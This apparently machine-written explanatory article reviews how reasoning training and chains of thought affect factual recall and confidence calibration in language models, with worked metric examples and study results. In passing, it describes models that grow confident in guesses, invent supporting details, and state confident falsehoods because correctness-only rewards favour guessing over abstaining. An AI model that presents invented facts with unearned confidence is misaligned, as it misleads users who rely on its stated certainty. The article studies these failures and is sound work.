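# Reasoning Training and the Calibration of Factual Claims in Language Models

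## What calibration means and how models are trained to reason

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's confidence matches how often the forecaster is right. A weather service is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when it forecast a 70% chance of rain. The same idea applies to language models, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and which many people now use to look up facts. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right.

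Since late 2024, developers have trained language models to reason at length in writing before they answer. These reasoning models, including early examples such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, far outperform their predecessors in mathematics, science and programming. The training's effect on plain factual claims is less clear. Nobody can derive a poet's birthplace as they would a proof, and reasoning about it at length could help a model notice that its answer is doubtful or merely lead it to produce arguments for that answer. Published results conflict, partly because researchers have used the same name for different measurements.

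### Training a model to reason

A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. It began as a prompting technique. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) notes that a few worked examples in the prompt, or just the phrase "Let's think step by step", lead a model to write intermediate steps and do better on complex tasks. The steps help because a model computes each token from the text before it, so each intermediate result it writes becomes input for later tokens. Reasoning models don't need such a prompt because their training has made them write long chains by default, with checks, false starts and changes of plan.

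The usual training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Developers who applied reinforcement learning to earlier language models mostly trained a second model on human preferences and let it grade the responses. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models that introduced the name RLVR, replaced that learned grader with a checking program. For a prompt x and a response y, the reward is

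v(x, y) = α if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise,

with α set to 10. Training maximizes this reward minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The method suits any task with a mechanical check, such as comparing a final number with an answer key. The Tülu developers used about 30,000 prompts, drawn from two mathematics collections and from instructions whose constraints a program can verify. The gains stayed close to what they had trained. In the model with 8 billion parameters, the score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the score on PopQA, a test of factual recall, moved from 29.3% to 29.1%.

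A reward only grades a response, and some algorithm has to turn the grades into changes in the model's weights. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a common choice. Its predecessor needed an additional "critic" model to estimate how much reward to expect on a question. GRPO gets that estimate from a group of sampled responses. When Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, the model wrote 16 responses to each question and a rule-based checker gave each one a reward r. Every response then received an "advantage":

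A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative advantage, with limits on how much one update can change the model. Suppose that 4 of the 16 responses are right and that the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question does not push the probability of any response up or down.

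With this recipe, accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Guo and colleagues required only that the reasoning come before the answer and sit between the right markers. The responses still grew longer during training, and they more often included verification, reflection and attempts at alternatives.

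This reward has no term for confidence, which matters for factual claims. A lucky guess receives as much reward as a careful derivation, and "I don't know" receives the same zero as a confident falsehood. Guessing therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

Some reasoning models are hybrids whose thinking a user can switch on or off. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's developers built one. They first fine-tuned the model on examples of long reasoning and then ran GRPO on 3,995 questions with automatic checks. They then mixed in examples without a chain of thought, so that one set of weights learned both modes. A flag selects the mode, and a token budget can cap the length of the thinking. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared stated confidence across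 model pairs. They switched the thinking off by placing an empty thinking block at the start of the response, so the model went straight to its answer.

Hybrid models let experimenters compare answers with and without thinking while keeping the weights the same. But those weights have been through reasoning training in both modes, so the comparison tests the effect of thinking, not of the training. Testing the training requires comparing separate models, which usually differ in other ways too. The option to turn thinking off is also disappearing from frontier models. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, in late November 2026 users could still turn thinking off in Claude Sonnet 5 but not in the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic also does not release the raw chain of thought, and users get at most a summary written by a different model.

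### Four properties of a factual answer

Accuracy is the share of a model's answers that are right. Calibration is how closely the model's confidence matches that share. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Willingness to abstain is how readily the model declines to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know", when it would otherwise hallucinate, meaning present a false statement as fact.

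A model can have any of these without the others. One that gets 30% of obscure questions right and assigns 30% confidence to each answer is inaccurate but perfectly calibrated. One that assigns 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated. Abstention depends on how a model behaves as well as on the information it has. A model may assign 20% confidence to an answer and still assert it, while a model that declines every question never states a falsehood but is useless. Answering above some confidence threshold and declining below it is sensible, but it works only if confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination is therefore important for abstention, even though calibration gets most of the attention.

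### Where the confidence comes from

Researchers studying calibration need a confidence score for each answer, and they have three main sources. One is token probabilities, which the model assigns to every possible next token as it generates text. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean over the answer's tokens so that the score does not depend on the answer's length. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, use a variant in which they show the model its own proposed answer, ask whether it is true or false, and take the probability of "True" as the score. Both methods require access to the probabilities, and *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) points out that most deployed models do not expose them.

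Measuring agreement among repeated samples requires no such access. The researcher asks the same question many times, with some randomness in the output, and counts how often each answer appears. If 14 of 20 samples give the year 1912, the confidence in 1912 is 70%. This method requires 20 responses instead of one, and someone has to decide which differently worded answers mean the same thing.

Verbalized confidence is the confidence a model states when asked. Yoon and colleagues, for example, offered ten levels from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". The method takes little compute and works with any model. The stated number could be a readout of the token probabilities, or it could reflect a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* treats which explanation is right as an open problem.

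The three sources can disagree about a single answer from one model. A model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it in all 20 samples, for an agreement of 100%, yet state 80% confidence when asked. Earlier comparisons differ on which source is best, and Kim and Kang found that this is partly due to how token confidence is measured. They tested five open models on four question sets, for 20 combinations in all. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they read the token probabilities. The average token confidence was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Token confidence was worse than stated confidence at ranking right answers above wrong ones after the bare question, but better on average after the original prompt. In 8 of the 20 combinations,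 changing the text switched which source was better, by a margin that chance would not explain.

Kim and Kang ran these models without a thinking mode. With thinking on, token probabilities are harder to interpret as confidence, because the chain of thought has often settled the answer before the model writes it. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) examined models that rate emotions on a numerical scale. In all three reasoning models tested, turning on thinking pushed the probability of the chosen rating close to 1.0. Recalling facts is a different task, but the same mechanism should apply. The probability of the final token measures how firmly the chain points to an answer and barely reflects doubts about the chain itself. Repeated sampling can still detect such doubts, because each sample starts a new chain.

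For these reasons, one study may find that reasoning severely harms calibration and another that it improves calibration, without contradiction, if one used token probabilities and the other asked the model to state its confidence as a number.

### Measuring confidence

Take N answers. Let cⱼ be the confidence in answer j, and let zⱼ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

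ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · |accₖ − confₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in group k, accₖ is the share of them that are right, and confₖ is their mean confidence. A value of zero means perfect calibration. The grouping is a convention. Kadavath and colleagues use ten groups with equal numbers of answers, while Kim and Kang use ten groups of equal width. The choice seems to matter little, at least in Kim and Kang's data, where changing the estimator moved the gap between stated and token confidence by at most 0.027.

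The Brier score does without groups. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1 / N) · Σⱼ (cⱼ − zⱼ)²

Lower Brier scores are better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. This property later made it useful as a training reward.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, with confidences c⁺ and c⁻. Then

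AUROC = P(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ · P(c⁺ = c⁻)

An AUROC of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all leaves it unchanged.

These metrics can diverge widely. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Model A gives every answer 70% confidence. Model B gives 90% confidence to 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and 80% to the other 40, of which only 13 are right.

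Model A has a single group, in which confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so its ECE is 0. Its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Its AUROC is 0.5 because all its confidences are equal. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy, like Model A's, gives an ECE of zero but no information about any individual answer.

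Model B's accuracy is 0.95 in the 90% group and 0.325 in the 80% group. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.475 = 0.22. The squared errors add up to 57 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81 + 13 × 0.04 + 27 × 0.64 = 20.8, for a Brier score of 0.208. There are 70 × 30 = 2,100 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher confidence in 57 × 27 = 1,539 of them, and 522 pairs tie. Counting each tie as half a pair gives an AUROC of 1,800 / 2,100, or 0.86.

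| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| B: 90% or 80% | 70% | 0.22 | 0.208 | 0.86 |
| C: always 95%, weaker version | 50% | 0.45 | 0.453 | 0.5 |
| C: always 95%, stronger version | 90% | 0.05 | 0.093 | 0.5 |

B is more useful than A, even though A's ECE is perfect and B's is poor. A user who keeps only the answers B gives at 90% confidence gets 60 answers, 95% of them right. A gives every answer the same confidence, so a threshold can only keep all of its answers or none, and relabelling doesn't change that. B is also easy to correct. Someone who has seen its record can read "90%" as 95% and "80%" as 32.5%, which lowers the ECE to 0 and the Brier score to 0.116 and leaves the AUROC unchanged. Before this relabelling, A and B have almost equal Brier scores, because A's failure to separate right answers from wrong ones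 and B's inaccurate confidence levels happen to raise the score by about the same amount.

Model C in the table shows how a rise in accuracy can mislead studies of reasoning training by improving calibration scores on its own. The model gives every answer 95% confidence, so at 50% accuracy its ECE is 0.45. If training raises accuracy to 90% without changing the confidence, the ECE drops to 0.05 and the Brier score falls from 0.453 to 0.093. However, the model still assigns 95% to every wrong answer, and its AUROC remains at 0.5. Because most models are overconfident, a reasoning model that solves more problems than its predecessor will often get better calibration scores simply because its accuracy is closer to its stated confidence. On a harder test, the same unchanged confidence can make calibration appear to have become much worse.

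Researchers can guard against this by comparing models on questions where their accuracy barely differs. Yoon and colleagues included trivia for this reason, since a chain of thought adds little there. Researchers can also report AUROC next to ECE, or the average confidence on wrong answers alone. If ECE falls while accuracy rises and AUROC stays flat, that is weak evidence that the model's confidence has become better at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

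### Early findings and rival expectations

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that large pretrained models, which have learned only to predict text, gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed the same for the pretrained GPT-4 on an exam-style test, but reported that post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, significantly worsened calibration.

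Studies disagree about how general that damage is. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) traces it to the training objective. Ordinary text prediction and fine-tuning on example responses both use a proper scoring rule, but training on preferences between pairs of responses does not. In three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model, the version with preference training was badly miscalibrated and the other two were better. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), however, found lower ECE and higher AUROC in post-trained Qwen3 models than in their base versions, at every size tested. The higher AUROC is the stronger evidence, because accuracy gains like model C's would have left AUROC unchanged. Even where post-training does harm calibration, the harm may be repairable, as in model B. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained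 on human feedback looked miscalibrated at first, but adjusting a single parameter, the temperature, made them fairly well calibrated on several tests. Changing the temperature spreads out or sharpens all the probabilities at once.

Reasoning training is a newer form of post-training, and there are decent reasons to expect it to help calibration. A chain of thought gives a model room to check an answer, notice that a date does not fit, and consider other candidates before it commits to a number. In earlier experiments by Kadavath and colleagues, models judged a proposed answer more accurately after seeing many of their own samples for the same question. A chain of thought that weighs several candidates gives the model similar material within a single response.

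One argument against expecting reasoning training to improve calibration is that the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, not on the stated confidence. A model can earn the full reward while stating 95% confidence every time. The stated confidence also comes after the reasoning and depends on it, so a fluent argument for a wrong answer may raise confidence in that answer, especially as models already tend to rate their own samples as more plausible than they should. The choice of training examples may also encourage overconfidence. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the developers discarded responses with wrong final answers and responses that clearly showed guesswork for the first stage of Qwen3's reasoning training. That is a reasonable way to teach problem-solving, but it leaves the model few examples of what to write when its reasoning hasn't settled the question.

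## How thinking before answering changes what a model can recall

Some questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, require no reasoning. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that thinking still lets models answer many such questions that they otherwise get wrong almost every time.

The researchers tested three hybrid models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, without web search. They ran each model with thinking on and off, so that a difference in results could not come from which facts the model had stored. They used SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up collection of 1,000 difficult short-answer questions, and EntityQuestions, whose questions are made by filling in templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?" From EntityQuestions, they drew 250 questions from each of four templates with too many possible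 answers for guessing to work.

They sampled up to 100 answers per question and measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If c of n samples are right, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If 2 of 100 samples are right, pass@1 is 0.02, pass@10 is 0.19 and pass@100 is 1.

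Pass@k was higher with thinking than without it for every model on both question sets, and the gap often widened as k grew. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, thinking nearly doubled pass@k. If thinking only made a model more likely to give right answers that already turned up fairly often without it, the gap should have closed as k grew. An answer that never appears in a hundred attempts without thinking is of little practical use, though a hundred samples can't prove that the model could never produce it.

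The gains from thinking do not seem to come mainly from breaking questions into steps. SimpleQA-Verified labels 903 of its 1,000 questions as needing only one step, and Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that thinking helped more on questions labelled as multi-step or as requiring reasoning. There were few such questions, so the estimates are imprecise.

### Extra computation

A language model does a fixed amount of computation per token, so a chain of thought gives it more computation before it answers. To test whether the extra computation alone helps, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again. Accuracy rose from 0.206 without thinking to 0.262 with the filler on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 0.457 to 0.554 on EntityQuestions. The filler carries no information, so the benefit must come from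 the computation the model does while processing it.

The length of the filler matters in its own right. To test whether the model performs better in thinking mode simply because it had more training in that mode, the researchers kept the mode on but wrote "Let me think." only once. This did worse than the full-length filler. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It answered 2019 without thinking and 2018, the correct year, with thinking, although its chain of thought did little more than restate the question and plan a search it could not run. It also answered 2018 with the long filler, but not with the single phrase.

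On SimpleQA-Verified, the gains from filler grew up to about 2,048 tokens, then shrank steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. No length of filler matched real thinking over the whole range of k. For single answers, however, ordinary thinking scored 27.9% and 56.9% on nearly the same two sets of questions, only one or two percentage points above filler. The content of the chain of thought seems to matter most for the answers that are hardest to reach.

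### Recalling related facts

The chains of thought listed candidate answers, described searches and recalled facts related to the question, but rarely contained deductions. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve, much as thinking of one concept brings related ones to mind in people. They call this factual priming.

To test this, the researchers used another model to extract the facts from each chain of thought. They removed facts that merely repeated the question, and facts that linked either the correct answer or the model's own answer to the question. With thinking off, Gemini 2.5 Flash did considerably better when given the remaining facts as context than when given meaningless text of similar length. Supplying the facts in place of the chain of thought, with thinking on, worked better still, and on EntityQuestions it matched full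 thinking at a small fraction of the length. A stricter filter that removed every fact mentioning the answer weakened the effect but did not eliminate it.

In one example, a model was asked to name the tenth king of Nepal. Without thinking, it answered Jitari Malla. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers then turned thinking off and gave the model the same list without the statement that identified the tenth king, and it again answered correctly. When given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. This is an unusually favourable case, since a list in order of succession strongly suggests the next name.

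Models can also be trained specifically to do this. In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write out linking facts, with a reward based on whether a second, frozen model could then answer the question. After a further stage of ordinary reasoning training, Qwen3-8B answered 44.9% of HotpotQA's multi-step questions correctly, compared with 41.8% after reasoning training alone. However, the models received up to ten retrieved facts with each question, so the test did not measure memory alone.

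### False facts along the way

A model that primes itself with recalled facts may get them wrong. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check the facts in 100 chains of thought per question. They called a chain clean if every fact in it was true and hallucinated if at least one was false, and dropped chains that had no facts or had facts that Gemini could not judge.

On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of reasoning chains with no false facts ended in a correct answer, against 26.4% of chains with a false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. The checker was instructed to mark a fact as false if it found no evidence either way, so it probably marked some true but obscure facts as false. The researchers checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with all of them. This is reassuring, but the sample is very small.

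These gaps exaggerate the harm that false facts do, because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. Suppose a model gets an easy question right in 90% of its chains and a hard one in 10%, whether or not a chain contains a false fact. Suppose also that 80% of the chains on the easy question contain no false facts, compared with 20% on the hard one. With equal numbers of chains for each question, 74% of the chains without false facts end in a right answer and 26% of those with false facts do, even though the false facts don't affect the answers.

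Comparing chains for the same question controls for its difficulty. The researchers took questions with at least ten clean chains and ten containing a false fact, plotted the success rate of the chains with false facts against that of the clean ones, and fitted a line. A slope of 1 would mean no effect. The slope was 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions, so a question that the model gets right in 50% of clean chains would be answered correctly in about 42% or 43% of chains with a false fact. The pooled success rates fall further, by more than a third on one dataset and more than half on the other, so much of the pooled difference reflects the difficulty of the questions.

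Even the smaller effect is uncertain. Some of the success rates for clean chains are estimated from only ten chains, and random error in these rates would by itself flatten the line. A false fact may also result from an earlier mistake, as when a model settles on the wrong person and then recalls "facts" that fit. Showing that false facts cause wrong answers would require inserting or correcting facts in otherwise identical chains.

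The audit could still be used to choose among chains. In a simulation, keeping only chains that recalled some facts raised accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 30.2%, and keeping only those whose facts were all true raised it to 31.3%. On EntityQuestions, the same two filters raised accuracy from 56.9% to 58.4% and 59.8%, respectively. A checker that can search the web could usually look up the answer directly, so this filtering is not much use as a product. Gekhman and colleagues see the result more as a reason to reward true intermediate statements during training.

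### Stored and unstored facts

Thinking can help a model recall a fact only if its weights contain the answer in some form. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but cannot retrieve. They gave each model the Wikipedia passage in which a fact appears, cut off just before the key name. With thinking off, the model had to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of the model's responses to either task were right.

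The test for knowing a fact was stricter. The model had to pass the same threshold on each of four questions without seeing the passage, two in each direction. For the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, two questions would ask for the club and two for the band.

The researchers tested 13 models on 2,150 facts. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of them, but without thinking they failed to recall a quarter to a third of all the facts. The last two columns below, calculated from the study's full results, show how many of the missed facts the models could recall with thinking.

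| Model | Stored | Stored and known without thinking | Other stored facts recovered by thinking | Unstored facts recovered by thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 58% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 64% | 17% |
| GPT-5 mini | 82.8% | 43.5% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.5% | 66.4% | 42% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.1% | 45.0% | 42% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 27B (prompted to reason) | 76.4% | 36.2% | 21% | 2% |

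Calderon and colleagues report that models trained to think recover 40–65% of stored facts. For unstored facts, they give 5–20% in their main text and 5–15% beside a chart, while their full results imply about 4–19%. These percentages are unreliable for the strongest models, which had few unstored facts. Gemini 3 Pro's 16% is about six facts out of 40. GPT-5 mini's 19% is more reliable because it is based on roughly 360 facts. A model may get unstored facts right by inferring them from others, or the storage test may have failed to detect that the model had stored them.

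The test can also err in the other direction, because a passage of about 100 words narrows down the possible answers, and some informed guesses may be counted as stored facts. Still, the last two columns differ greatly, as one would expect if thinking mostly helps a model find facts it has already stored. Thinking also helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20.1 points for rarely viewed Wikipedia pages and by 11.3 points for popular ones.

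Those results concern large models and fairly prominent facts, and thinking helps far less with a smaller model and more obscure facts. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, built questions from 791,060 facts in Arabic Wikipedia and counted a fact as known if at least 75% of a model's sampled answers were right. Thinking raised the share of known facts for Google's Gemma 4 12B from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English. More than three quarters of the facts remained unknown in both languages.

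### Why longer thinking stops helping

An earlier study, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025), seems to contradict this. It gave 14 reasoning models more time to think about factual questions by raising the effort setting or token budget or, for some open models, by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop. Accuracy mostly stayed flat. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens for almost no gain. Wrong answers often became more common. For the open model gpt-oss-20b, their share rose by 25 percentage points on SimpleQA, the question set from which SimpleQA-Verified derives.

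Most of the conflict comes from a difference in what the studies compared. Gekhman and colleagues compared thinking with no thinking, while Zhao and colleagues mainly compared long thinking with shorter thinking. When Zhao and colleagues switched thinking off in the models that allow it, they also found that thinking usually helps. The table shows three of their results on SimpleQA. The last column, calculated from the others, gives accuracy on the questions the model answered.

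| Model and mode | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 20.1% | 24.5% | 55.4% | 45% |
| GPT-5, low effort | 41.4% | 14.9% | 43.7% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, off | 12.6% | 29.1% | 58.3% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, on | 22.4% | 48.1% | 29.5% | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B, off | 3.8% | 77.1% | 19.1% | 5% |
| Qwen3-8B, on | 3.3% | 30.0% | 66.7% | 10% |

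GPT-5 doubled its accuracy with an average of 477 reasoning tokens, and its wrong answers fell. Gemini 2.5 Flash mainly attempted far more questions, and about the same share of its attempts were correct. Its recall may still have improved somewhat, since the questions it had previously declined were presumably harder. Qwen3-8B recalled nothing extra but declined to answer much more often. Accuracy alone would show a gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash and none for Qwen3-8B, but not that wrong answers rose by 19 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and fell by 47 points for Qwen3-8B.

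The two studies also tested models differently. Zhao and colleagues usually told models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know", so accuracy depended partly on how cautious a model was. They also judged one response at a time, whereas the most striking gains in pass@k come from right answers that appear in only a few of many samples.

Their explanation for the flat accuracy is that thinking adds no information. Let A be the true answer to a question c, and let p̂ be the trained model. Whatever the model writes, and whatever final answer R̂ it gives, depends on A only through p̂. It follows that

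I(A; R̂ | c) ≤ I(A; p̂ | c)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If there are m equally likely answers, a standard result called Fano's inequality turns this into a limit on accuracy:

P(R̂ ≠ A | c) ≥ 1 − (I(A; p̂ | c) + log 2) / log m

If the model learned nothing about a person's birthday in training, then I(A; p̂ | c) = 0 and m = 366, and the model must be wrong at least 88% of the time however long it thinks. This bound is loose, and in practice the model would be wrong far more often. The theorem limits what a model can extract by thinking, but it allows a model to extract less when it answers without thinking, so it is compatible with the recovery of stored facts that Calderon and colleagues report.

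Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on a set of hard research questions, with and without a search tool. With the tool, more thinking raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without it, nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

The gains in the filler experiment also levelled off and then reversed. A moderate amount of thinking seems to retrieve most of what a model can recall, and further thinking mainly gives it more chances to grow confident in a guess. In one chain, gpt-oss-20b went from suggesting that something happened "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of it, inventing supporting details along the way. On SimpleQA, 95.0% of the new wrong answers that gpt-oss-20b gave at high effort were to questions it had declined to answer at low effort.

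### Training a model to recall

Standard reasoning training rewards mathematics and code, so models may never have learned to think well about what they remember. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found weak evidence of this in four reasoning models. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt improved the models' recall by 0.8 points on average. It lowered three of the models' scores on mathematics problems, but GPT-5.2 improved on those too.

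They then trained gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, with a reward of 1 for an exactly matching answer and 0.5 for one that contained the reference answer. Under a lenient measure that ignores phrasing, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on new TriviaQA questions, from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, which come from Google searches, and from 3.5% to 4.1% on SimpleQA. The SimpleQA change is too small to distinguish from chance. Under exact matching, the TriviaQA score rose from 36.5% to 63.6%, but much of the extra gain comes from the model learning to give short answers in the expected form.

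The model may not have learned to reason better. Its chains of thought grew only from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and Ma and Hewitt found no consistent improvement in them. Often the right answer simply appeared sooner. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model wavered before answering "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model immediately named Rudyard Kipling.

A second experiment suggests that this kind of training can work without any reasoning. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for correct answers given without a chain of thought, and removed test questions about facts that appeared in training. Accuracy rose by an average of about 27% in relative terms. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, went from 30.2% to 46.4% on Natural Questions. Accuracy on SimpleQA again did not improve meaningfully.

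The trained models needed only one or two samples to match the original models' results with 16 or 32, but the originals had nearly caught up by 256 samples. Training had mostly made the models more likely to give right answers that they could already produce occasionally. Thinking seems to have a different effect in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, where the gap between answering with and without it persisted or widened up to 100 samples. So the gains Ma and Hewitt report may come as much from this shift in probability after training as from better thinking. They did not test pass@k, which would help distinguish the two.

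### What better recall implies for confidence

Gains in pass@k alone provide almost no information about a model's confidence. A correct answer that appears in 2 of 100 samples counts as a full success at pass@100, even if nothing in the model's output indicates that it is the right one. If confidence were measured by agreement among samples, that answer's confidence would be 2%.

The results on consistency are more encouraging. For most of the models trained to think, Calderon and colleagues found that thinking increased the number of questions that a model answers correctly in nearly all of its samples. The Gemma 3 models, which had no such training and were only prompted to reason, gave right answers on more questions but less reliably. The models differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that training made the difference. In the models that became more consistent, samples should agree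 more on many right answers after thinking. The study did not measure whether agreement also rises for wrong answers, which matters just as much for discrimination. The same uncertainty applies to training that shifts probability towards one answer, because a model could become more consistent in its errors too.

Sampling several separate reasoning chains may show a model's uncertainty better than generating one long chain. Zhao and colleagues found that raising o3-mini's reasoning effort on SimpleQA made it less cautious and increased its share of wrong answers by 12 percentage points. Taking a majority vote over 15 short attempts instead reduced that share by about 5 points without changing accuracy, mostly because the majority often declined to answer.

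A long reasoning chain is also often a sign that the model does not know the answer. Before its additional training, Ma and Hewitt's model used an average of 41 reasoning tokens on TriviaQA questions it got right and 174 on those it got wrong. Aijaz and colleagues found that two of their models, Gemma 4 12B and gpt-oss-120B, reasoned for roughly twice as long when they did not know a fact, although a third, Qwen3.6-35B, showed no difference. A model could in principle state lower confidence after a long chain.

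The chain of thought behind an answer gives a reader only limited evidence that the answer is correct. In Gekhman and colleagues' audit of SimpleQA-Verified, 58.6% of the chains in which every checked fact was true still led to a wrong answer.

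## Stated confidence in reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts

Users can rarely tell from a chain of thought whether the answer is right, so the model's stated confidence is often their only guide. Yoon and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that reasoning models state their confidence more accurately than non-reasoning models. They compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters.

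### Matched models on trivia and exam questions

Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. TriviaQA and NonambigQA, a set of unambiguous questions from Google searches, mainly test recall. The other four sets are the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro, two collections of difficult multiple-choice questions. Each model was prompted to reason its way to an answer, assess its confidence in that answer step by step, and choose one of ten confidence levels, the highest of which counted as 95%.

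Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six question sets. They report that the reasoning model did better on every calibration metric in 33 of the 36 comparisons and had a lower AUROC in the other three. Their full results contain a fourth exception, on MMLU-Pro's mathematical questions, where the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen had a worse ECE (0.105) than its counterpart, Qwen2.5 (0.094). The preprint also gives identical figures for two reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 with thinking on. One set is probably a copying error, which would put six of the 36 comparisons in doubt.

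The reasoning models were more accurate on nearly all of the exam questions, and higher accuracy alone would improve their calibration scores. The trivia questions are a better test of calibration because the two models in each pair are generally closer in accuracy. The table shows three pairs whose figures are not in doubt, with the reasoning model listed second.

| Model | TriviaQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | NonambigQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
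|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 | 81.4% | 0.084 | 0.675 | 64.0% | 0.246 | 0.643 |
| GLM-Z1 | 82.4% | 0.029 | 0.777 | 57.0% | 0.209 | 0.721 |
| Qwen2.5 | 71.8% | 0.129 | 0.769 | 51.7% | 0.297 | 0.720 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| EXAONE-3.5 | 71.5% | 0.130 | 0.749 | 51.1% | 0.302 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE-Deep | 68.7% | 0.104 | 0.763 | 45.2% | 0.288 | 0.743 |

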